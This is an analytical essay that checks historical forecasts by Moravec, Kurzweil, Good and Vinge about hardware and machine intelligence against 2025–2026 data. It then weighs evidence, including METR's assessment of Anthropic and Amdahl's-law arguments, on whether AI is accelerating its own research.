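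| Moravec, 1988 | $10,000 buys 10 trillion operations per second | 2020 or 2030 | True by 2017 | Fairly |
| Moravec, 1998 | Supercomputers exceed 100 million MIPS | About 2008 | True by 2006 | Very |
| Moravec, 1998 | $1,000 buys 100 million MIPS | Before 2030 | Roughly true in 2025 for graphics cards, far off for ordinary processors | Depends on the count |
| Vinge, 1993 | Hardware levels off if there will be no Singularity | Early 2000s | Clock speeds did, for a different reason | Disputable |
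| Kurzweil, 2001 | Supercomputers match the brain | 2010 | Two or three years late | Very |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Moore's law ends | 2019 | Transistor counts are still rising | Fairly |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Personal computers match the brain | 2020 | False | Very |
| Kurzweil, in Computerwoche | $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second | 2020 | False | Very |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | $1,000 buys 2 × 10^16 calculations per second | 2023 | False | Very |
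| *Machine ability* | | | | |
| Good, 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1972–1989 | False | Very |
| Good, 1962 | Machines that design better machines | 1978 | False | Very |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 2000 | Didn't happen | Very, but he gave only a probability |
| Moravec | Robots with minds like a lizard's | 2010 | Probably late | Hard to judge |
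| Kurzweil, 2001 | Computers read and model documents | 2010s | Roughly true | Fairly |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open | No agreed test |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A computer passes a demanding Turing test | 2029 | Open | The test has written rules |
| Moravec | Robots with minds like a human's | 2040 | Open | Hard to judge |
| *Acceleration* | | | | |
| Moravec, 1998 | The doubling time falls below a year | No date | False so far | Very |
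| Kurzweil, 2001 | The doubling time falls to about 10.5 months, by his formula | 2026 | False | Very |

Good's two similar hardware forecasts had very different outcomes. By the late 1960s, the fastest logic circuits switched in about a nanosecond, a million times faster than the millisecond a neuron takes to recover after firing. But each clock cycle in a computer must be long enough for signals to pass through many circuits in a row, and processors didn't reach a billion cycles per second until 2000.

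Moravec's 1974 forecast isn't in the table because it depended on an Apollo-sized project that never happened. His next forecast assumed the kind of effort that went into the weapons laboratories. Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, later ran the first computer to exceed a trillion operations per second.

### What $1,000 buys

Moravec's target was 100 trillion operations per second for $1,000, and Kurzweil's was 20,000 trillion for the same price. Prices have almost doubled since they set these targets, so a fair test is a computer that cost about $2,000 in 2025. That would buy a machine with AMD's 16-core Ryzen 9 9950X processor ($649 at its launch in 2024), or one with a cheaper processor and Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080 graphics card ($999 at its launch in 2025).

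The processor has 16 cores, each of which can complete at most eight instructions per clock cycle. At its top speed of 5.7 billion cycles per second, it can complete at most 730 billion instructions per second (16 × 8 × 5.7 billion), though real programs run far fewer. The graphics card has 10,752 arithmetic units, each of which can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle. At 2.62 billion cycles per second, they perform 56 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers. But each instruction controls 32 units at once, so the card carries out only about 880 billion instructions per second.

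| Device | What counts as an operation | Trillions per second | Share of Moravec's target | Share of Kurzweil's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryzen 9 9950X | An instruction | 0.73 at most | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| Ryzen 9 9950X | 32-bit arithmetic | 4.4 | 4% | 0.02% |
| RTX 5080 | An instruction | 0.88 | 0.9% | 0.004% |
| RTX 5080 | 32-bit arithmetic | 56 | 56% | 0.3% |
| RTX 5080 | 16-bit arithmetic | 113 | 113% | 0.6% |
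| RTX 5080 | 4-bit arithmetic | 900 | 900% | 4.5% |

Moravec stated his target in instructions per second, and by that measure computers are more than a hundred times too slow. Computers would need about 25 more years to reach it at the doubling time of three and a half years that Coyle and Hampton found for ordinary processors.

But by Moravec's own method, the graphics card's arithmetic is the better measure of its power. He rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for its chess, although he put its general-purpose power at only a thousand MIPS. He also derived his figure for the brain from edge detection in images, which is the kind of work graphics cards do best.

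A 32-bit operation may count as more than one instruction. Katja Grace (2015) of AI Impacts used a conversion by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in which 2.3 million MIPS correspond to about a trillion arithmetic operations per second. If this ratio still holds, the RTX 5080 runs at about 130 million MIPS, and Moravec's forecast came true about five years early. If each operation counts as only one instruction, the forecast is less than one doubling away, with several years to go.

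One of Moravec's smaller forecasts failed because of the same split between processors and graphics chips. He expected chips with several processors to exceed 100,000 million instructions per second (MIPS) within about a decade. Intel's four-core Core i7 of 2008 could reach at most about 51,000 MIPS, while Nvidia's GTX 280 graphics chip, from the same year, did about 930,000 million arithmetic operations per second.

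Moravec's prediction about memory has held up less well. He estimated that a brain's connections store the equivalent of 100 million megabytes, and he predicted that cheap machines of the 2020s would have that much memory as well as the necessary speed. The RTX 5080 has 16,000 megabytes, about one six-thousandth of his figure. Even a computer with 128 gigabytes of main memory has less than a seven-hundredth. Moravec thought computers would keep about one megabyte for each MIPS because customers wanted that balance, and he warned that machines with much less memory would seem fast but run only small programs. Disks are cheap enough to come much closer to his figure, but they are far too slow to supply data at the rate such a processor needs.

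Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 was wrong however the operations are counted. He assumed that brain-like calculations would be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. Using shorter numbers has achieved part of this saving. The RTX 5080 does 16 times as many operations on 4-bit numbers as on 32-bit ones, but even its 4-bit speed is 22 times too slow for the forecast. Nvidia advertises twice that speed by including operations that the card can skip because they involve zeros. A stricter count would halve the speed instead, by treating the multiplication and addition needed for each connection in a neural network as one operation.

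If performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, as Epoch AI measured for AI chips, the RTX 5080 is about seven and a half years short of Kurzweil's target by the 4-bit count and more than 14 years short by the 32-bit count. Kurzweil had argued that even large errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power would move his dates by only a few years. That was true at the pace he expected, a doubling every 10.5 months, because a 22-fold error would then move a date by about four years. At the slower pace, the same error moves it by nearly twice as much.

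An earlier test, in the blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), used a less suitable machine, Apple's iMac Pro. The post compared the iMac Pro's 11 trillion calculations per second with the 20 million billion that Kurzweil had predicted for a computer costing about $6,000. It put the shortfall at about a thousandfold, though the two figures give about 1,800. It also credited the speed to the computer's 18-core processor, when it came from the graphics chip. The iMac Pro went on sale in December 2017 and cost less than $10,000 without the most expensive processor, so it met the test Moravec had set in 1988 despite falling short of Kurzweil's prediction.

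Kurzweil came closer with supercomputers. His *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010) answers a critic who had called his forecast of 20 million billion operations per second by 2009 "laughably wrong". Kurzweil replied that IBM was already building such a machine, Sequoia, for 2012, and that it would be nearly eight times as fast as the leading machine of 2010. Sequoia's theoretical peak speed did reach the forecast figure, and China's Tianhe-2 exceeded that figure in the TOP500 test in 2013. The same error can be described as a factor of eight in speed or as a delay of two or three years, and Kurzweil and his critic each chose the description that suited them.

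### Why processor speeds levelled off

Clock speeds stopped rising quickly around 2004, close to the time given in Vinge's levelling-off test. But the cause was leakage and heat, not the failure to automate design that Vinge had given as the reason.

Engineers had predicted this. The programmer Dan Luu recalls in *Futurist predictions* that around 2001 they so widely expected the end of Dennard scaling that undergraduate classes discussed it. They also expected the wires between transistors to increasingly limit speed, a problem that smaller transistors wouldn't fix.

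Design automation kept up with the growing complexity of chips. The chip in the RTX 5080 has 45.6 billion transistors, over a thousand times as many as Intel's Pentium 4 of 2000, and nobody could lay out that many without software. Vinge's explanation still has some merit, because by 2004 engineers were getting less and less extra speed from each transistor they added to a single core, and their tools did not solve this problem. But they could still design larger chips with more cores.

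The warning sign Vinge described therefore never appeared. Its absence removes one reason to doubt his main forecast but is only weak evidence for it.

### Dates for intelligent machines

Good's guesses of 1959 and 1962 were wrong. His forecast for 2000 is harder to judge, because he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not, and a forecaster who gives something a 60 per cent chance should expect to be wrong two times in five. But Good was too early three times, which suggests that he underestimated the difficulty.

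Good was much more accurate about how such a machine would work. He expected a very large artificial neural network with millions of units operating in parallel. It would learn what words mean through positive and negative reinforcement, so its designers wouldn't have to solve all the problems of semantics first. Today's language models broadly fit this description, although Good also thought tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons.

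In 2026, AI systems solve mathematical problems that almost no mathematician can solve, and they write a large share of the software at some of the companies that develop them. They are well beyond the uninspired translators and poets that Good described in 1962 as a consolation prize. But no system meets his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which must far surpass everyone at all intellectual activities. People still decide which research questions to pursue, and they often have to step in when a task takes an AI system several hours.

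Vinge's abstract predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023, but the essay itself allowed until 2030. He also didn't say how anyone would recognise such intelligence. On a lenient reading, his example of a person with a PhD and a good workstation already qualified in 1993. A strict reading also requires superhuman intelligence to be driving technological progress, which no agreed measurement shows yet. In 2030, a reasonable person could call the forecast right or wrong, depending on the reading.

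Moravec's lizard prediction has a similar problem. He had expected household robots that could do many jobs by 2010, but the common ones that year were vacuum cleaners, which did one. Their computers weren't necessarily the obstacle. In 2004, the self-navigating vehicles at Seegrid, a company Moravec had co-founded, carried computers that performed a billion operations per second, which he estimated was about the brainpower of a guppy.

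Kurzweil's most accurate predictions about machine ability concerned specific tasks. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. In 2001 he expected computers to be able to read on their own by the second decade of the century, after which people could have them read the world's literature. Language models began learning from enormous collections of text towards the end of that decade. They can answer detailed questions about what they read, though how far they understand it is still disputed.

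### Who marked Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil has made far more dated predictions than the other three, and at least four published audits have scored them.

| Judge | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 78% correct, 8% "essentially correct", 12% partly correct, 2% wrong |
| *Assessing Kurzweil* | For 2009 | About half right |
| Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong | 105 for 2019 | 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false, 52% false |
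| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% correct |

Kurzweil judged his own predictions generously. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct because people carried phones and music players in their pockets, giving a travel jacket with 18 pockets as one example. He marked "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" correct by counting cameras and music players as portable computers. Many of the 147 predictions were also easy, such as the prediction that portable computers would be much lighter and thinner than they had been ten years earlier.

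"Essentially correct" meant that Kurzweil expected the prediction to come true within a year or two. He defended this category by citing his bet against the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor about whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. They put up $20,000 in 2002, and the winner's chosen foundation gets the money. In a film by Kurzweil, an AI character called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. In that case Kapor would win the bet, but Kurzweil argues that his own vision would still be essentially right, because Kapor thinks Kurzweil's prediction is off by centuries. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks the event will never happen. But it's a bad rule for testing a theory of how quickly technology improves, because the theory is supposed to predict the dates.

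Judges disagree more when predictions are vaguely worded. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) cites a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010, with images written directly to people's retinas. According to the magazine, he could claim to be technically correct because he meant that small computers would be embedded in other things. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* argued in his favour that misunderstandings lower his score, because assessors who misunderstand an unclear prediction usually end up with one that is false.

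The predictions for 2019 had the most careful audit. Armstrong, a researcher who had also run the audit for 2009, used 34 volunteers, 24 of whom judged all 105 predictions. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, he recalled thinking that a roughly even split between true and false predictions for 2009 was pretty good for ten-year forecasts. The twenty-year forecasts for 2019 did much worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* quotes two that assessors marked false, one about phone calls with convincing three-dimensional images of the other person and one about an artificial environment that people can touch.

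Luu's score of 7 per cent for Kurzweil comes from a different list of predictions, so it doesn't directly contradict the others. He also gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, so Kurzweil's score is ordinary for a futurist. Scores depend heavily on how bold the predictions are. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100 per cent, mostly by betting against other people's bold claims.

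The kinds of mistakes Kurzweil made are more informative than the percentage of predictions he got right. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* who had graded both sets of predictions thought that he overestimated changes in hardware and biology but was generally much better on software, such as speech recognition and machine translation. This is only one grader's impression, and some of the software arrived late, but the pattern is awkward for a theory whose best data concern hardware.

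### The forecast of further acceleration

Moravec's 1997 data end with a machine that provided 119 MIPS per $1,000. Comparing that machine with the RTX 5080 and the Ryzen is also a simple way to test whether the doubling time kept shrinking. The table uses the same $2,000 computers, which cost about $1,000 in 1997 money.

| What counts as an operation | Average doubling time since 1997 |
|---|---|
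| Processor instructions | 26 months |
| 32-bit arithmetic on the graphics card | 18 months |
| 4-bit arithmetic on the graphics card | 15 months |

Even the last count, which compares 4-bit sums with the full instructions of 1997, gives a longer doubling time than the 12 months Moravec reported for the late 1990s. If computing had kept doubling every year, the 2025 machine would be 35 times as fast as the 4-bit figure indicates. It would be even faster if the doubling time had shrunk as Moravec and Kurzweil expected.

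Moravec and Kurzweil predicted how much computing power a fixed sum would buy. The faster growth of AI supercomputers comes mainly from higher spending, so it doesn't make the forecast correct.

Luu argues that Kurzweil could have avoided the mistake by asking engineers why chips were improving instead of extending a curve. As he remembers it, chip makers in those years were racing to beat the industry's official roadmap, which briefly made progress look faster than exponential, and people in the industry didn't expect this to last. He also thinks that a single data point from before silicon chips caused much of the bend in Kurzweil's fitted curve for transistors. Luu is relying on memory and his reading of the chart rather than on measurements, but the later slowdown fits his claims.

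In 2001 Kurzweil also predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. He wrote that it was already rising by almost half a year annually, but according to Luu the actual gain at the time was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. The annual gain never reached one year, and by 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029.

Moravec's date in the 2020s required computing per dollar to double only about every 20 months, so it could be roughly right even if he was wrong about acceleration. The arrival of the hardware is therefore not evidence that progress sped up.

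Moravec extended a price curve, so anything that kept prices falling would have made his forecast come true. The hardware's arrival therefore doesn't show that computers' help with design produced it. Video games created a mass market for graphics cards, chip makers spent heavily on smaller transistors, and AI researchers found that neural networks can work with low-precision numbers. All of these chips required design software, but we can't tell from their release dates how much later they would have come out with worse tools.

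## How much of the improvement came from computers' part in design?

Chip makers couldn't build modern processors without design automation, but the history of these tools gives little reason to think they made progress accelerate. There is better evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. In November 2026, an outside group estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, although Anthropic withheld much of the evidence.

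### Other reasons why computing improved

Design tools and computing power would have improved together even if the tools had done nothing to speed up computing. Faster computers can run better design software, larger chips give companies a reason to buy it, and chip sales pay for both the software and the factories. The industry's wage bill also grew with computing power.

Smaller transistors are the most obvious alternative cause. While Dennard scaling lasted, each new generation of chips had room for twice as many transistors, and they switched 40 per cent faster. Two copies of an old processor on a new chip could therefore do up to 2.8 times as much work per second as the original. A company that doubled up its processors this way every two years could have doubled its chips' total speed every 16 months without any new circuit design. That is only somewhat slower than the growth Nordhaus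 measured between 1985 and 2006, when computation per dollar doubled every 11 to 14 months.

The calculation overstates manufacturing's contribution, because two copies of a processor help only with jobs that split evenly between them. Computers also helped to make transistors smaller. Engineers use computers to predict how light will distort the pattern on a mask, and correct the mask in advance. So part of the gain from manufacturing belongs to the design loop, if the loop is defined broadly enough to include this work.

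Research budgets also grew, as Bloom and colleagues' count of researchers shows. A growing market lowers prices too, by spreading the cost of design over more chips. If a chip costs $40 million to design, each buyer pays $40 towards the design when the company sells a million chips, but 40 cents when it sells 100 million. Competition can cut prices without any technical change, by reducing the seller's profit. Moravec named competition and the industry's growth alongside better tools.

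### Comparisons that could isolate the tools

A change in growth soon after a change in tools would be better evidence than two trends that rise together. The one promising case is 1985, when Intel introduced logic synthesis and automatic layout with its 386 processor. In Nordhaus's data, the doubling time of computation per dollar fell from 39 months in the decade before that year to 11 months in the decade after. But makers of IBM-compatible personal computers were also competing on price by then, and a method that Intel used for part of one processor couldn't have changed prices across the whole market at once. Intel's transistor counts also didn't grow any faster after it introduced these tools.

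One could separate the effect of design tools from that of competition by comparing companies that faced the same market but adopted the tools at different times. Suppose that two companies each need 24 months to design a processor. One buys new software and cuts this to 18 months, while the other keeps its old software and cuts it to 22. Of the six months the first company saved, about four came from the software and two from whatever helped both companies. This comparison could mislead if better-run companies buy new software earlier.

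Comparing processors with memory chips gives a rougher test. A memory chip is mostly one small circuit repeated millions of times, so it needs much less design work than a processor with as many transistors. If design tools determined how fast chips improved, processors should have started catching up with memory chips as the tools spread. Yet the capacity of new DRAM chips doubled every 18 months for the two decades up to 1998, while Intel's transistor counts doubled every 2.4 years between 1982 and 1993.

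Design tools are unlikely to have caused acceleration if the chips that needed them most grew more slowly than the chips that hardly needed them. The slower growth could also mean that design work was holding processors back, in which case better tools were very valuable.

### The limit on partial automation

Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that while people do most of the thinking, a faster tool shortens only part of the job, so progress should accelerate dramatically only when machines take over nearly all of the work. In the 1960s, Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, hoped that his team could use its tools to build better tools. No explosion followed, and Yudkowsky, in his debate with Hanson, titled his post on the case "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive".

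Even instantaneous software can't make a 100-week design more than ten times as fast if people still do ten weeks of the work. In general, if software does a share p of the original work, s times as fast as people did, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work automated | Speed-up if software is 10 times as fast as people | Speed-up if software is infinitely fast |
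|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 10 | no limit |

The effect on a whole generation of chips is smaller, because manufacturing and testing also take time. If a 24-month generation consists of 15 months of design and nine of manufacturing and testing, automating 90 per cent of the design leaves 1.5 + 9 = 10.5 months, so the generation arrives only 2.3 times as fast.

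Faster computers also speed up design by less and less if people keep doing a fixed share of the work. Suppose that software does 90 per cent of the work and starts out no faster than people. The first doubling of its speed makes the project 1.8 times as fast, but the fifth makes it only 1.2 times as fast as it was after the fourth. For the acceleration to continue, machines must keep taking over more of the work that people still do.

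With this reply, defenders can still predict an explosion, but they lose the historical evidence for it. If partial automation has little effect on the pace of progress, the shrinking doubling times on Moravec's chart can't be evidence that computers were speeding up their own design, and defenders must again argue from Good's hypothetical machine.

It is also hard to say when machines do "nearly all" of the work. The chip industry estimated that design tools made one kind of chip about 190 times cheaper to design between 1993 and 2009. If that is right, then by the formula software had taken over about 99.5 per cent of the work that chip would have required with 1993 tools. Companies responded by designing far larger chips, which kept their engineers busy. A runaway therefore requires machines to do nearly all the work on the newest design, including any tasks that didn't exist before.

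### AI systems that design chips

Google's AlphaChip is the best-known attempt to have AI take over a step of chip design. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described it in the 2021 *Nature* paper *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*. AlphaChip places a chip's macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories, one at a time on a grid. Other software then places the small logic cells, and a formula scores the layout by the length of its wires and how crowded it is. AlphaChip learns from these scores, and practice on earlier chips helps it with new ones. Mirhoseini and her colleagues reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those that took engineers months.

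Google has since used AlphaChip for several generations of TPUs, its AI chips. Google reports that AlphaChip's layouts used 3.2 per cent less wire than its engineers' layouts on the TPU v5e, 4.5 per cent less on the v5p and 6.2 per cent less on Trillium, the next generation. Shorter wires reduce power use and signal delay, but AlphaChip laid out only some of the blocks on each chip, so the gain for the whole chip was smaller than these percentages.

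The time saved recurs with every new chip, but it doesn't grow. If layout used to take two months of a 24-month project and now takes almost none, every generation takes 22 months. Progress is 9 per cent faster from then on, but it doesn't keep accelerating. The growing savings in wire look more like a feedback loop, but they come from only three chips, and there is a limit to how short the wires can get.

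Other researchers doubted that AlphaChip was better than existing methods. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the parts that Google hadn't released and tested the method on public designs. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) reported that commercial software usually did better, as did simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the helpful ones. The chip-design researcher Igor Markov reached similar conclusions in a 2024 critique and complained that the *Nature* article left out results that readers needed to judge it.

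In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied that the San Diego team had given the program no practice on earlier chips, used far less computing power, stopped training too soon and chosen outdated test chips. They also pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. *Nature* investigated the complaints, let the article stand and published an addendum.

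Training on earlier chips was central to Google's claim about AlphaChip, so a test without it doesn't test the full method. Google used confidential designs for this training, so outsiders can't repeat it. Google's continued use of AlphaChip suggests that its engineers find it helpful. But AlphaChip would have to beat the best conventional software, not just Google's engineers, to show that AI sped up chip design, and nobody outside the company can check whether it does.

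Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, improves program code instead of layouts. Language models suggest changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU, and Google's engineers adopted the change after checking that the circuit still worked. But its developers acknowledged that ordinary synthesis software had independently found the same saving later in the design process. The change may therefore not have improved the finished chip.

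AlphaEvolve had a clearer effect on the training of Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve itself uses. It made one matrix-multiplication routine 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The routine must therefore have taken up about a twentieth of the training time, so even eliminating that time would have saved only about 5 per cent. Halving the training time would take 69 successive cuts of 1 per cent. The 1 per cent is a one-off gain, but AlphaEvolve also cut the time needed to optimise such a routine from months to days, and Google can repeat that saving whenever it needs to optimise another.

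Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect gains of this kind to cause "growth spurts" that may not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each need 50 units of computation, and AI can improve only one. However much AI improves that process, the total can't fall below 50 units. Some processes also have limited room for improvement. If a routine already uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency, no discovery can more than double its speed. Cunningham's team expects AI to help most where results are easy to check, as with AlphaEvolve's routines, and less with the design of new kinds of models.

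### What Anthropic reports about its own research

AI research has more work for machines to take over than chip layout does, and new software, unlike a new chip, doesn't have to be manufactured. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) contains the most detailed figures on how much of this work its Claude models do, all of them reported by the company itself.

| Measure | Change | Drawback |
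|---|---|---|
| Share of the company's new code that Claude wrote | From a few per cent before February 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Counts lines, whether they matter or not |
| Code per engineer per day | 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic says that this almost certainly overstates productivity |
| Researchers' own estimates of their output | 4 times as much as without AI (median of 130 staff, March 2026) | Anthropic thinks that the true figure was somewhat lower |
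| Claude's success on the most open-ended programming tasks | From 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026 | Another copy of Claude judged success |
| Speed-up of a small training program | From about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026 | Depends on how inefficient the original program was |
| How often Claude's suggested next step beat the researcher's | From 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had taken a detour |

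On the last measure, Claude's suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time when the researcher's own choice had been strong. Choosing what to work on is the part people still do best, and by Amdahl's law that part limits how much the whole process can speed up. Anthropic has already met another form of this limit, because Claude now writes code so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck.

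The post's most impressive example is an experiment on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week closing 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Teams of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer well to full-sized models.

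In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the company had shown only faster coding under human control. He undersells the experiments, but he is right that people remained in charge. A later Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development shows the same limit. In it, Anthropic's own models rated Claude as "leading" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but "leading" still meant working under supervision. The technology writer Ramez Naam pointed out that September, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, that the company's graph shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90 per cent of the tasks but completing none autonomously.

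Naam found a similar limit in data from OpenAI, which are also self-reported. OpenAI's models completed 86 per cent of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, without help. For tasks of about 15 minutes, the success rate was about 80 per cent, and no higher in July than over the first seven months of 2026. On standard coding tests, Claude Mythos Preview reached 80 per cent on tasks that take people three hours, or 12 times as long. The tasks and models differ, so the ratio isn't exact, but it is a reason for caution in judging research ability from benchmarks.

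Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology complains in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

### A twofold speed-up inside one company

Staff from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026, interviewing employees and examining unpublished data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to a causal test of AI's effect on AI research.

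METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the change, which rules out a major rival explanation. Nobody has managed to rule out such an explanation for design tools and chips.

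METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that share applies to the extra 0.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. But METR calls the share very uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025.

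The estimated speed-up depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and only 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two more of METR's doubts: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later change.

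Employees reported a much larger effect. In informal polls in October, they estimated that the newest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In an earlier review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Still, individual employees could work much faster while the company as a whole sped up only modestly. By Amdahl's law, making 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast would make the whole only twice as fast.

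Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This may well be a good reason for secrecy, but it means readers have to rely on METR's judgement for the causal claim.

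Anthropic's safety policy includes a causal test. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company will consider AI to have "dramatically accelerated" progress if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if the change plausibly comes from AI rather than more computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met both conditions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early-warning threshold.

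A doubling could still be a single step up to a faster but steady pace. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that public models alone would fit one jump, at Claude Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. He thinks unreleased models rule this out, because adding them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. But these are only a few extra models over a few months, which is little evidence for distinguishing a single step from continuing acceleration.

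### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Faster progress does not necessarily lead to still faster progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the two cases with a reproduction number that has a threshold at 1, much like k in Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor example. Progress can be rapid below the threshold, and a system can pass the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration.

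Cunningham and colleagues derive a similar condition from three quantities. Suppose that AI algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient while the number of researchers and chips stays the same. Let a be the percentage change in the rate of discovery that follows directly, before AI's help with the research is counted. Let c be the percentage by which the more efficient algorithms raise AI's abilities, and b the percentage by which a 1 per cent rise in those abilities speeds up discovery. Progress accelerates without more people or chips if:

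a + b × c > 1

For example, if a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8, the total is 0.8 and progress slows down. If AI becomes twice as useful to researchers, so that b is 1, the total rises to 1.2 and progress accelerates. The total can stay below 1 even if machines do all the research.

From the available data, Cunningham's team estimates that for acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the figure has been about 9 per cent. At that rate, a ten-point gain would make research 2.4 times as productive, when it would need to be four times as productive. The 9 per cent comes from engineers' reported speed-ups, so it may be too high for the same reasons as other staff surveys. But it has been rising, and Cunningham's team doesn't rule out crossing the threshold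 soon. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the team call the calibration "very loose".

Naam is more sceptical. He estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is to sustain itself, whereas the figures of Cunningham and colleagues imply a factor of only 1.7. These estimates are too far apart to show whether a modest further improvement in AI would be enough or would fall far short.

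*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the wider debate. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of progress requires more research spending, so ideas are probably getting harder to find. A growing budget, which was also one of the rival causes of improvement in the history of chips, can hide falling returns to research. Naam argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration at all, but METR's report has since weakened that argument, at least for Anthropic.

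On the other side, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. He expects AI to find many overlooked improvements by being extremely persistent. The resulting acceleration could be large, but its duration would depend on how many easy improvements are left. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches clears them quickly and then stops being useful, unless somebody builds a taller one.

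A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible shows how much speed-ups depend on whether easy improvements remain. According to The Decoder, contestants made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, or about 4 per cent per step, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took about 16 hours of human work. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. So far, AI agents have made only small contributions to the contest. By contrast, Claude's 52-fold speed-up in Anthropic's test started from a program that had been optimised less thoroughly.
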